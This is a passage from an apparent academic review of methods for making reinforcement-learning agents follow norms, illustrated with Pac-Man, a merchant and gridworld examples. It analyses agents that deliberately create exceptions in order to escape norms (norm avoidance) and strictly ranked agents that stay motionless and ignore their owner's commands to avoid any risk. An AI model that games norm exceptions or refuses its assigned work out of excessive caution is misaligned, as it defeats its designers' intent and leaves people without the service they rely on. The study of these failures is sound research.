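Read literally, the definition requires both excuses at once, but his test cases treat either as enough.

The agent also needs to determine whether it was responsible for suspending the norm. During training, it learns how likely each action is to lead to a suspension. It counts as responsible if it could have chosen an action less likely to lead to one. Pac-Man is therefore responsible if it walks towards an orange ghost, but not if a ghost corners it.

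*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) had already compared several remedies, and the thesis describes three. All three rank the agent's objectives in lexicographic order, so a lower objective decides only between actions that are equally good on every higher one.

- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself suspended, and then maximises reward.
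- **Lex-C** adds two objectives just before reward. The agent tries to reach as many of its goals as possible, and then to do forbidden things as little as possible, whoever suspended the norm.
- **Lex-O** uses almost the same order as Lex-C, but forgives an agent that suspended a norm on a compliant path to a goal.

Alcaraz tested them in six small environments without randomness. They cover every possible combination of three factors: whether the agent suspended the norm, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether suspending the norm also serves a second goal.

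| Situation | Exception | Desired behaviour | Remedies that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car faces a blocked road with no detour | It may drive on the pavement if the road is blocked | Drive on the pavement | All |
| The same car has a long detour available | As above | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| An energy agent wants to stock up cheaply | It may buy from the national grid if it took less than the optimal amount from a shared pool | Take the optimal amount and buy nothing | All |
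| The same agent can leave energy for its neighbours | As above | Share energy, then buy | Lex-O |
| A tram could wait for more passengers | It may exceed the speed limit if it is late | Leave on time | All |
| The same tram is at a very busy stop | As above | Wait, then shorten the next stop | All |

An agent that simply maximised reward behaved correctly only in the first case. Lex succeeded in four cases, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. The difference between Lex-C and Lex-O depends on a debatable judgment about the energy agent, which shares with its neighbours and then uses the exception that sharing created. Alcaraz thinks the agent should reach both goals, but says that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which by that standard gets all six cases right.

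In the Pac-Man example, Lex should stop Pac-Man from seeking out orange ghosts, but not from eating one that happens to corner it. Lex-C should protect that ghost too, unless eating it helps Pac-Man reach a goal. So the ghost's protection depends on what the designer lists as a goal. If "eat ghosts" is on the list, Lex-C allows Pac-Man to eat the ghost.

Alcaraz argues that writing norms more carefully is not a plausible solution, because conceptual flaws in computer science, such as integer overflows and biased data, have often gone unnoticed. That is a good reason not to rely on careful writing alone, but careful writing can still help. For example, the exception for orange ghosts could apply only if Pac-Man was standing still when the ghost arrived, and LTLf can express this condition.

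Tighter wording can also exclude people with a genuine reason to use an exception. A law against adopting dogs during a lockdown would have stopped people who had always wanted one. Similarly, a tighter norm would forbid a Pac-Man to defend itself against an orange ghost it meets on its way to the last pellet. Alcaraz tries to avoid this with remedies that depend on why the agent ended up in the exceptional situation.

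The formal constraints don't cover agents that work together. Two logging robots could each create the exception that the other needs, and neither would be responsible for suspending its own norm. Alcaraz also acknowledges that no existing method rules out norm avoidance.

### Penalising every side effect

Researchers have also tried to do without a list of harms, by penalising an agent for any unnecessary change to its surroundings. In the framework of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives

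r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

at each step. Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. An agent can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough, but it should walk around a vase when that costs only a few steps.

If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent tries to prevent irreversible changes that it didn't cause. In one test, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. A garden robot with this baseline would have a reason to stop an owl from catching a mouse.

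Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. In a test with this baseline, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and then puts it back. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. A robot that earned points for carrying toads off a road would have the same reason to carry them back.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems with a "stepwise inaction" baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in the latest step only. To detect delayed effects, they simulate the future with and without the latest action, keeping the agent inactive from then on. If the agent has just put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks only in the version that includes that action, so the agent is penalized immediately. This resembles comparative harm with "do nothing" as the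 default action.

The simplest measure of deviation asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. However, it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead asks how many states have become harder to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x in the set S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the version without discounting, it is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach x.

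Suppose a machine can fell the ten trees in a wood but cannot replant them. If a state records only which trees are standing, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The machine can reach all of them at first, but only 512 after felling one tree, so the penalty for that tree is 512/1,024 = 0.5. Felling the second makes another 256 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.25. The penalty for the tenth is only about 0.001, roughly 500 times smaller than for the first. Someone who cares about the wood as a habitat would probably want the penalty to increase as fewer trees remain.

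The formula protects options, so a plant benefits only if losing it would remove some of them. If the robot can plant a new tree wherever it felled an old one, every state remains reachable, and the version without discounting gives no penalty for felling. The state records that a tree is standing there, but not which tree it is. A robot could also shut a hedgehog in a shed overnight without a penalty, as long as the animal survived and the robot could let it out. The formula gives hedgehogs the same protection as vases. A robot that lets the tomatoes die by doing nothing also gets no penalty, because it has not deviated from the baseline of doing nothing.

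Turner and colleagues generalised the idea in attainable utility preservation. Their method penalises an agent for changing how much reward it could obtain under each of a set of additional reward functions, whether the change is a gain or a loss. Arbitrary functions protect a tree only by chance. If one of the functions rewards healthy trees, felling a tree counts as a change, but the designer has gone back to listing what deserves protection.

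In the very small gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues, both measures avoided the undesirable behaviours when combined with the stepwise baseline. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, offered a harder test. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die out by simple rules, and it scores agents on their task and on how much they disturb the patterns around them. Agents trained only for reward did well on the task but caused large side effects.

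These measures look at what the agent can still do or how much has changed. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari et al., 2022) instead adds to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others in the environment will be able to do afterwards. This could protect the hedgehog in the shed, because it can't look for food there. But the designer first has to describe what a hedgehog is trying to achieve. An oak does not act, so somebody would have to write a reward function for it, which raises the same problem as the utility function for a tree.

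### Letting people label harm

People can also judge concrete scenes, which spares the designer from defining harm in advance. Annotators did this for the Jiminy Cricket benchmark, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. It covers 25 text adventure games, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. Together the games have more than 2,000 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. The annotators went through the source code and labelled actions as good or bad, as affecting the player or others, and with a severity from 1 to 3, which gives twelve possible labels. The labels ignore context, so breaking into a house is always labelled bad, whatever happened before.

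Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) checked these labels in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*. They showed crowd workers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 preceding turns of the game, and collected five judgments per scene. The workers agreed with the original label on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, on both that and the target 50% of the time, and on the complete label 24% of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues concluded that finer labels are noisier, and used only "good" and "bad" in their evaluation.

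The severity labels look unreliable. When the workers agreed with the rest of the label, they chose the same severity only about half the time (24 out of 50), and random guesses among three levels would match a third of the time. Overall agreement was bound to fall as the labels became more detailed, since random guesses would match one of twelve labels less often than one of two. Some of the disagreement may also reflect the context, which the workers saw and the original labels left out.

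Without severity, kicking a dog and killing it receive the same label. Violation specifications have the same problem.

The agent that Ammanabrolu and colleagues built, GALAD, doesn't train on these labels. It uses Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of moral judgments about everyday situations, such as that killing a bear is wrong. Delphi is too large to consult at every step, so they used it to train a much smaller model that suggests commands. Each example of a command counted in proportion to

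1 − P(bad),

where P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the action is bad in its context. A command with a P(bad) of 0.9 therefore had only a tenth of its normal influence. The smaller model learned to suggest fewer harmful commands, and the game-playing agent could choose only from its suggestions. GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with strong earlier methods, and its task performance was 4% better than the previous best.

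This can cover harms that no designer thought of, since Delphi can judge any action described in words, but its judgment cannot account for what the description leaves out. If the description includes only the player cutting the long grass, Delphi's judgment will not take the nest into account.

Later work has moved from human labels towards labels from language models. Pan and colleagues used them for MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 set of text games. In *Patronus*, Sagar had the language model Qwen3-14B relabel the scenes in Jiminy Cricket under five headings, such as care versus harm and fairness versus cheating, which designers can weight separately. Three runs of the model largely agreed, but a model can repeat the same mistakes in every run. When Sagar checked 150 of the judgments, he fully agreed with only 70.7% and considered 19.3% completely wrong.

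Qwen3-14B sometimes labelled hurting an animal as harm and sometimes did not, and it was just as inconsistent about damage to objects. It is a small model by current standards, and Sagar expects larger ones to be more consistent.

Another error occurred in the game *Enchanter*, where the model labelled the warning a player receives when trying to enter a dangerous area as an act of care by the player. Sagar's method makes actions with good labels more attractive, so the error gave the agents a reason to keep walking towards danger. One of them did this much more than the others.

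With *Enchanter* excluded, Sagar's agent accumulated about a third as many bad labels as two earlier agents for the same amount of progress. All of the agents completed less than 7% of the games on average, so they may not have reached many of the harder choices. The comparison also uses the same labels that guided Sagar's agent. If the model failed to label an injury to an animal, nothing steered the agent away from causing it, and the injury did not lower the agent's score.

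## Choosing the penalty weights

Even a perfect label protects a ghost only if the penalty attached to it is large enough. A scared ghost is worth 200 points, so a penalty of 201 may look sufficient. Pac-Man would then lose a point by eating a ghost and would have no reason to chase one, but it would also have very little reason to be careful. Suppose, as an illustration, that a shortcut past a scared ghost saves 14 steps, and therefore 14 points, but carries a 1% chance of running into the ghost. With a penalty of r, taking the shortcut changes Pac-Man's expected score by

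14 + 0.01 × (200 − r).

At r = 201 this comes to 13.99, so Pac-Man takes the shortcut. It stops doing so only when r exceeds 200 + 14/0.01 = 1,600, eight times the value of the ghost.

In general, if a violation earns v points, and a risky route earns g points more than a safe one but leads to a violation with probability p, the penalty has to exceed v + g/p for the agent to prefer the safe route. The penalty has to be larger when the risk is smaller, so if the chance of meeting the ghost were 0.1%, it would have to exceed 14,200. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much the agent will give up to make a violation less likely, and designers have to decide how much that should be even if they all agree that eating ghosts is wrong.

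### The smallest penalty that works

A program can calculate the penalties if the agent's world is small enough. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed a way to do this in 2021 for agents with hand-written ethical rewards. Neufeld and colleagues adapted it in 2025 to norms written as violation specifications, treating each norm as a separate objective alongside the agent's ordinary reward.

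The calculation starts by finding every policy that could be the best one for some choice of weights. Value iteration, a standard way of solving an MDP, computes one number for each state. *Convex hull value iteration* computes a set of vectors for each state, with one entry per objective, and drops the vectors that no choice of weights would make the best. On the small map where the merchant can spare a tree or fell it, his three policies have these values, with γ = 0.9:

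| Policy | Discounted violations | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the tree | 0 | 75.4 |
| Fell the tree | 0.656 | 143.0 |
| Stay with the bandits | 0 | −10.3 |

Felling the tree counts as 0.656 of a violation because it happens four steps into the journey, and γ⁴ = 0.656. Staying with the bandits can be ruled out, since sparing the tree earns more and involves no more violations.

The designer then ranks the norms in lexicographic order, with the ordinary reward last, and the program selects the best policy under that order, which here is to spare the tree.

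Finally, a linear program finds the smallest weights that make the selected policy better than all the others. (A linear program minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities.) With one norm and two policies, there is a single inequality:

75.4 > 143.0 − 0.656r.

The penalty r must therefore be greater than about 103. With several norms, the program minimises the sum of their weights.

Neufeld and colleagues calculated weights for three sets of norms in the merchant's world:

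| Norms | Smallest weights |
|---|---|
| Reach the market before sundown; avoid dangerous areas | 15.5 and 57.5 |
| Avoid dangerous areas; hand over the goods if attacked in one | 2.9 and 67.7 |
| Do not extract wood at a tree | 88.1 |

In the first set, the norm about the deadline ranks above the norm against danger, and the merchant can only reach the market by crossing a dangerous area. With only the norm against danger, he circles near his home until time runs out. With both norms, he crosses one dangerous area, sells his goods before sundown and stays out of a second dangerous area, although the route through it has more resources.

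The deadline ranks higher but has the smaller weight, probably because the merchant already earns money at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there, whereas the penalty for danger has to outweigh the resources on the other route. In the second set, the norm against danger needs a weight of only 2.9. A merchant who enters a dangerous area in that set and does his duty loses his goods, which is already a strong deterrent. The comparison is not exact, because Neufeld and colleagues also forced him to keep moving towards the market.

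These weights measure how tempting a violation is, not how bad it is. The weight of 88.1 depends on what the merchant can earn from wood. A tree with an owl's nest in it would get the same weight as an empty one if both yielded the same timber. If the price of wood rose, the smallest sufficient penalty would rise too, even though cutting down the tree would do no more harm than before.

The permission to take wood when the merchant has none is again a refund, here of 88.1 points. In the test by Neufeld and colleagues, this permission takes effect only after 15 steps. The merchant leaves the first tree alone, fells the second, and obeys the ban from then on. He doesn't have to retrain when the permission takes effect, because he has learned a separate value function for each norm. The software can switch each function on or off, and at most has to solve the linear program again.

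In the worst case, the number of policies the calculation must compare is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Five actions and 100 states could give 5¹⁰⁰ policies, a 70-digit number, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. For the deadline and the danger norm, the computation took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. A laptop was enough for the other two sets of norms.

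### Searching for a penalty in Pac-Man

Pac-Man has far too many states for this method, so in 2026 Neufeld and colleagues searched for good penalties by trial and error. An optimisation program picked a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm. For each set of penalties, they trained five agents, let each play 1,000 games, and rated the results with a formula that combined compliance and game score. The program used the ratings to pick the next set, and stopped after 100 sets.

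The best penalty for the vegan norm was 1,637. As the penalty rose, the agents ate fewer ghosts and scored fewer points, until both figures levelled off. Many penalties on that plateau work about equally well, so the exact number matters little. It is close to the 1,600 in the shortcut example only by coincidence, since that example uses invented numbers. But the best penalty was about eight times the points a ghost is worth, which fits the argument that a penalty has to deter agents from risking violations as well as from committing them deliberately.

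The search also takes a lot of computing. Some sets of norms required 20 million training steps per agent, which took about five hours on one core. At that rate, training 500 agents takes roughly 2,500 core-hours. Neufeld and colleagues also tried the search in the merchant's world. It found different weights from the exact method, which looks for the smallest weights, but the merchant learned the same policy.

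With the penalties fixed, they trained 20 new agents for each combination of norms and learning algorithm, and tested each agent on 10,000 games. The two algorithms were deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each move, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. "Hungry" is the duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and "stop" is the duty to give up a turn after eating one.

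| Norms | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games in which the hungry duty was violated | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 (if all were forbidden) | 65% (if it applied) | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 (if all were forbidden) | 73% (if it applied) | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
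| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 0.024 | – | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | – | 12% | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | – | 6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.093 | 41% | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | 0.206 | 17% | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | PPO | 0.400 | 5% | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan and stop | DQN | 0.860 | 12% | 77% | 856 |
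| Hungry, vegan and stop | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

Under the vegan norm, the number of ghosts eaten fell from about 3.7 per game to fewer than one per hundred games. Agents that learned from images of the screen ate even fewer, about one per thousand games.

The average score dropped from about 1,490 to between 840 and 870. Eating 3.7 ghosts is worth about 740 points, but the DQN agents' score fell by only about 620. They made up some of the lost points by winning more games, perhaps because an agent that doesn't chase ghosts spends less time near them. A perfect player that obeys the norm could score 995 in this maze. The DQN agents reached 87% of that, while the agents without norms reached 83% of the 1,795 points they could have scored.

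### When Pac-Man ought to eat a ghost

The hungry duty and the vegan norm cannot both be satisfied in a game where Pac-Man scores 100 points. Neufeld and colleagues gave the duty higher priority, so an ideal agent would eat exactly one ghost, in time to fulfil the duty. The PPO agents came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the duty in 4% of games. They ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% they broke both norms, eating a ghost but also failing in the duty.

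The DQN agents, in contrast, played badly, with an average score of 44. They ate a ghost in at most 9% of their games and violated the duty in 41%. In the remaining half, they did neither, but they avoided the conflict only because their score never reached 100, the deadline for the duty.

Neufeld and colleagues tuned the penalties for this pair of norms on PPO agents and then reused them for DQN. The result suggests that penalties suited to one learning algorithm can fail badly with another. When they added the duty to stop, with its own set of penalties, DQN agents did much better and won 77% of their games. An extra norm can hardly have made the conflict easier, so the earlier failure was probably due to the penalties or the training rather than the norms themselves.

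In the search, a larger penalty for missing the duty generally led to fewer missed duties, and a larger penalty for eating ghosts led to fewer ghosts eaten. But when the penalty for eating ghosts was too large, the agents missed the duty more often. Large values of either penalty lowered the score.

A vegetarian Pac-Man can satisfy both norms by eating the permitted blue ghost, but DQN agents still failed to fulfil the duty in 17% of games and ate an average of 0.21 forbidden orange ghosts per game. An alternative set of weights reduced these figures to 8% and 0.05 but lowered the score by about 40 points. The search had evidently not selected the best weights available. Five agents per proposal may be too few to tell good penalties from lucky training runs.

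### A punishment of any size

In 2022, Neufeld had shown that, in one sense, the size of the punishment doesn't matter. Her agent learns one value function for game points and a separate one for punishments. If V_p is the expected total punishment when each violation costs p, and V_q is the total when it costs q, then for every policy

V_p = (p/q) × V_q.

Doubling the punishment doubles every policy's total punishment, so the same policy still has the smallest total. Neufeld therefore set the punishment to −1 throughout.

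This is true of the norm by itself, but to choose a move, Pac-Man also has to consider the game points. It can multiply the punishments by a weight w and add them to the points. A punishment of 1 with a weight of 1,637 then has the same effect as a punishment of 1,637, so the designer still has to find the right value for w. Neufeld therefore refers to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method for calculating it.

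Ranking the objectives avoids the need for a weight. At each step, Pac-Man keeps only the moves with the smallest expected punishment, then picks the one among them with the most expected points. In a tiny maze with one ghost, ranking and weighting produced the same policy. Agents following it ate 0.14 ghosts per game and won 82% of their games, while an agent without norms ate 0.85 and won 68.5%.

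### The car that never leaves the garage

In the larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld's Pac-Man agent, which ranked the norm against eating ghosts strictly above scoring points, stayed on its starting square. It could not violate the norm there, but leaving carried some risk of eventually eating a ghost. Under a strict ranking, no number of points can compensate for any added risk, so standing still was the best policy.

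Neufeld and colleagues describe the same problem in a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Whenever the car is on the road, it has some chance of colliding. If that chance is zero in the garage, the car stays there and ignores its owner's commands and its less important norms. Similarly, a farm robot that ranks "do not run over hedgehogs" above "fill the cows' trough" would stay in its shed while the cows went thirsty. Strict ranking gives the cows no protection whenever helping them puts a hedgehog at any risk.

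Neufeld's ranking method, which compares moves by min(Q, C), can already be adjusted to tolerate small risks. Q is the expected total of punishments after a move, which is zero or negative, and C is a threshold. All moves with a Q above C count as equally good. Neufeld set C to 0, so Pac-Man always chooses a move with the least expected punishment. A threshold of −0.01 would treat all moves with fewer than 0.01 expected violations as acceptable, and Pac-Man could then choose between them by points. The designer would still have to choose the threshold, just as with a penalty.

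In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues softened the ranking in a different way. They start from a mathematical result by Sherali and Soyster (1983), which says that a weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking. If x₀ is the least important objective and x_k the most important, maximising

x₀ + b·x₁ + b²·x₂ + … + b^k·x_k

gives the same answer as the ranking for every b above some threshold. With a smaller b, a large gain on a lower objective can outweigh a small loss on a higher one. They build this into the formula that rates the agents during the search:

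ζ = E[G/G_max] + Σ b^w(i) · E[(M_i − v_i)/M_i].

G is the game score and G_max is the highest possible score. For each norm i, v_i is the number of violations in a game, M_i is the most violations possible, and w(i) is the norm's rank, which other norms can share. Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10. The agents never receive ζ, which is used only to select the penalties they train with.

The published results for the vegan norm let us estimate when ζ would be higher for standing still than for playing. Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts, so M is 4. This calculation assumes that the norm has rank 1 and that a Pac-Man who stands still scores 0 points and eats no ghosts. At b = 10, standing still gets a rating of 10. The DQN agents, with 869 points and 0.0089 ghosts per game, get 0.48 + 10 × (1 − 0.0089/4), or about 10.46, so playing rates higher. The order reverses when b is greater than about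 218. At b = 1,000, standing still gets 1,000 and playing gets about 998.

With two norms, b also determines how many violations of one are as bad as a single violation of the other. In the game with the hungry duty and the vegetarian norm, the duty has rank 2 and the ban on eating the orange ghost has rank 1. Pac-Man can miss the duty at most once per game and eat the orange ghost at most twice. At b = 10, missing the duty lowers the rating by 100 and eating one orange ghost lowers it by 5, so missing the duty once is as bad as eating 20 orange ghosts. At b = 100, it is as bad as eating 200.

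Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of b by recalculating the ratings of all their trial penalties in this game with different values. Larger values led to penalties under which the agents missed the duty slightly less often but ate many more orange ghosts, which earned them more points. They conclude that relaxing the ranking gives better results overall.

That conclusion depends on caring about both norms. Someone who thinks the duty takes absolute priority would accept the extra dead ghosts for a slight improvement in fulfilling it. The test is useful for showing the trade-off between the norms at each value of b, but it can't determine which b is right.

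### Levels and weights

In answer set programming, weak constraints have levels, which rank obligations strictly, and weights, which allow trade-offs within a level. Hatschka and colleagues recommend using different levels when one obligation is simply more important than another. Obligations that outrank no others get level 2, those directly above them get level 3, and so on. Level 1 is reserved for the small penalties that keep the solver from inventing obligations. If several lesser obligations together can match a greater one, they all belong on the same level, where three obligations with weight k are together as important as one with weight 3k.

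For the "weak vegan" Pac-Man, Hatschka and colleagues put sparing the blue ghost on level 3. They put the duty to stop and the ban on eating the orange ghost, with its exception, on level 2. In 1,000 games, this Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, compared with 13 blue and 18 orange under their ordinary vegan norm. The ranking appears to have shifted harm from the blue ghost to the orange one, as intended, though the exception for the orange ghost also contributed. Pac-Man still won 90% of its games under this strict ranking.

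This agent differs from Neufeld's motionless Pac-Man in how far ahead it looks. The answer set program considers only the next move, which usually carries no risk because no scared ghost is nearby, so the ranking rarely has any effect. An agent that considers its whole future will nearly always find some risk, and a strict ranking then decides everything it does. However, a Pac-Man that looks only one move ahead can walk into a corridor where it will later have no harmless move left.

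In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) instead give each traffic rule a penalty from 1 to 3 and look for the plan with the lowest total penalty. They want agents to be able to break minor rules in an emergency, such as a rescue, without treating all violations alike. An earlier version of their agent took the shortest plan in emergencies.

In their main example, a car can reach its destination by driving on while pedestrians are crossing or by entering a road marked "Do not enter". Each carries a penalty of 3 points. If the car keeps to the speed limit and the lights are green, the two plans have the same total, so the penalties don't favor the one that spares the pedestrians. Driving 20 miles per hour over the limit also adds 3 points. Tummala and Inclezan say that the scale is only an illustration, that experts should set the real penalties, and that the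 rule about pedestrians needs a refined penalty. Putting harm to pedestrians on a higher level would break the tie, but it would bring back the problem of the garage if the agent planned far enough ahead to find a small risk to pedestrians in every journey.

### Blocking forbidden moves

Penalties are unnecessary if a separate program, such as the normative supervisor, can stop the agent from making forbidden moves. Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on an agent that had learned to chase ghosts. The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts the agent ate from 1.74 to 0.043 per game, and the agent still won 91% of its games. Its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, mostly because it no longer earned points for ghosts.

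The supervisor can also keep Pac-Man from winning. When Neufeld and colleagues forbade it to enter the regions around the power pellets, it ate no ghosts but couldn't collect all the food, so it lost every game. When they closed off only the cells with the power pellets, Pac-Man could win, but did so in just 14% of games. The closed cells created new dead ends where ghosts could trap it. Its policy had also been learned without the norm and kept selecting moves that the supervisor blocked. If the next best move was to stop, Pac-Man could remain stuck until a ghost ate it.

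Neufeld compares using the supervisor alone to a car that detects only at the gate that a road leads through private property. The car obeys the norm by turning round, but it would have taken another route if it had accounted for the norm from the start. She therefore combined the supervisor with punishments during training. In the tiny maze, the supervisor alone prevented all violations but reduced the share of games won from 68.5% to 47%. With both, Pac-Man ate one ghost in 1,000 games and won 86% of them. In the larger maze, agents ate an average of 0.034 ghosts per game with punishments alone, 0.043 with the supervisor alone and 0.021 with both.

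Blocking moves leaves the agent's rewards unchanged, so it can still learn that eating ghosts earns points. Neufeld and colleagues noticed this when they tested a rule that lifted the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game after the first violation. Pac-Man committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain ban. They suspect that the points for the additional ghosts taught it to enter situations where eating one was unavoidable. They propose that the agent should not collect rewards for the results of a violation, which is sensible even though the rise from about 43 violations to 55 is small enough to be chance.

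### Repairing a policy

Looking several moves ahead is another way to improve on the supervisor. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) proposes "policy fixes" for agents that must follow a new norm before there is time to retrain them. An answer set program plans the next k moves, the agent makes the first, and the program plans again. The number k has to be small because planning for every possible future would take too long.

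The running example is a game called Gardener, in which an agent crosses a grid to a target cell as quickly as it can. Some cells contain plants, which stay where they are, or frogs, which move at random. The agent kills whatever is in a cell it enters. The norm is that the agent must not kill anything.

A *strict* policy fix minimises the worst-case total penalty for violations across everything the frogs might do. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one closest to its original policy. The published program puts possible harm to a frog on level 3, harm to a plant on level 2 and the original policy's preferences on level 1, so protecting plants, however many, never justifies risking harm to a frog, and avoiding a delay never justifies harming either.

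Planning two steps ahead is enough for the agent to walk round a plant. A frog is harder to avoid because it moves. If it hops about near the target, the strict fix keeps the agent at a safe distance, so the agent may never reach the target. For such cases, Adam and Eiter define a *utility-based* fix, which maximises the expected reward minus the penalties. This allows the agent to accept a small risk to the frog, but someone has to decide how many points to deduct for harming it.

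The two approaches can also be merged. In Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, policy fixes become part of the training of a deep-learning agent. Neufeld and colleagues compared their own penalties with both methods on the same game:

| Method | Norm | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties, PPO | Vegan | 89% | 839 | 0.005 |
| Penalties, DQN | Vegan | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
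| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegan | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Policy fixes | Vegan | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Penalties, PPO | Vegetarian | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |
| Penalties, DQN | Vegetarian | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegetarian | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | Vegetarian | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |

Penalties are clearly better for the vegan norm. For the vegetarian norm, the result depends on the algorithm. DQN agents with penalties had the highest score but more violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL. PPO agents had the fewest violations, but they left most of the permitted blue ghosts alone, which lowered their score.

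Policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL also require the designer to supply a model of how the game works, and planning slows each training step. Penalties require only the violation specification, but the agents trained with them in this comparison played more training games, and the search for good penalties took hundreds of training runs. An agent learning from penalties also has to break a norm to discover that the violation is penalized. This harms nobody in a simulated maze, but a mower trained this way in a real garden would have to hit some hedgehogs before it learned to avoid them.

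## Adding up harms to humans, animals and machines

The merchant's penalty for felling a tree depends on the price of wood, not on the harm it does. A utilitarian would set each action's penalty by how much worse off it leaves everyone it affects, and the agent would choose the action with the smallest total harm.

To calculate that total, a designer needs a size for each harm, a common scale for harms to different kinds of being, and a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

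H(a) = Σ wᵢhᵢ(a),

where hᵢ(a) is the share of its welfare that being i loses if the agent takes action a, and wᵢ converts that share to the common scale. Suppose a tractor's brakes have failed and it will kill either three sheep or a dog. If a sheep has a weight of 0.1 and a dog 0.2, the sheep add up to 0.3, so the tractor should hit the dog. If a sheep has a weight of 0.05, they add up to 0.15 and the tractor should hit the sheep. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to justify the weights.

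### Ninety-eight trolley problems

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines harms to humans, animals and robots in a single score. Its 98 test tasks are small gridworlds modelled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards fewer. The agent has to walk to a goal, and on the way it can push a bystander one cell or pull levers that switch the tracks. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. These points don't depend on what happens to the bystanders, which the software records separately as a moral cost.

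In one task, the trolley is heading for five people. The agent can let it continue, switch it to a track with three people on it, or push a bystander in front of it, which saves the five. An agent that minimises deaths pushes the bystander. Some of the other rankings that Rosen and colleagues test give top priority to a ban on pushing.

Their utilitarian ranking, or "morality chain", is to harm as few humans as possible, then as few animals as possible, then as few robots as possible. Each of these norms gets a score between 0 and 1, which is 1 minus the number harmed divided by the most that could have been harmed. If three humans out of a possible five come to harm, the score for humans is 0.4. The overall score is a weighted average of the three. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of each higher norm is

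(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference between two scores that the designer considers significant. Rosen and colleagues suggest 0.01 and work through an example with two norms, whose weights are 200 and 1. For three norms, the weights are:

- **Robots:** 1
- **Animals:** (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200
- **Humans:** (200 + 1 + 1)/0.01 = 20,200

The moral cost of an outcome uses the same weights, each multiplied by the share of possible victims harmed:

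| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| One human harmed out of five | 20,200 × 1/5 = 4,040 |
| Every animal harmed | 200 |
| One animal harmed out of five | 200 × 1/5 = 40 |
| One animal harmed out of 1,000 | 200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 |
| Every robot harmed | 1 |

The penalty for harming every animal in the task is about a twentieth of the penalty for harming one human out of five, whether there are two animals or 2,000. The penalty for harming one animal therefore depends on how many others are nearby. It is 200 for a sheep alone on the track and 0.2 for the same sheep in a flock of 1,000.

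Dividing by the maximum can even reverse the ranking. If a field contains one robot and 1,000 sheep, wrecking the robot counts as much as killing five sheep. Harming one human out of 200 scores 101, less than harming every animal. The ranking is reliable only when each victim makes up at least 1% of the possible victims of that kind, because β is 0.01. Groups of five or fewer, as in the task with the three options, are well within that limit.

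The overall score is also a poor guide to how an agent treats animals. An agent that saves every human but harms every animal and robot scores 20,200/20,401, or 0.99. An agent that harms one of five humans and no animals or robots scores 0.80.

### What the agents learned

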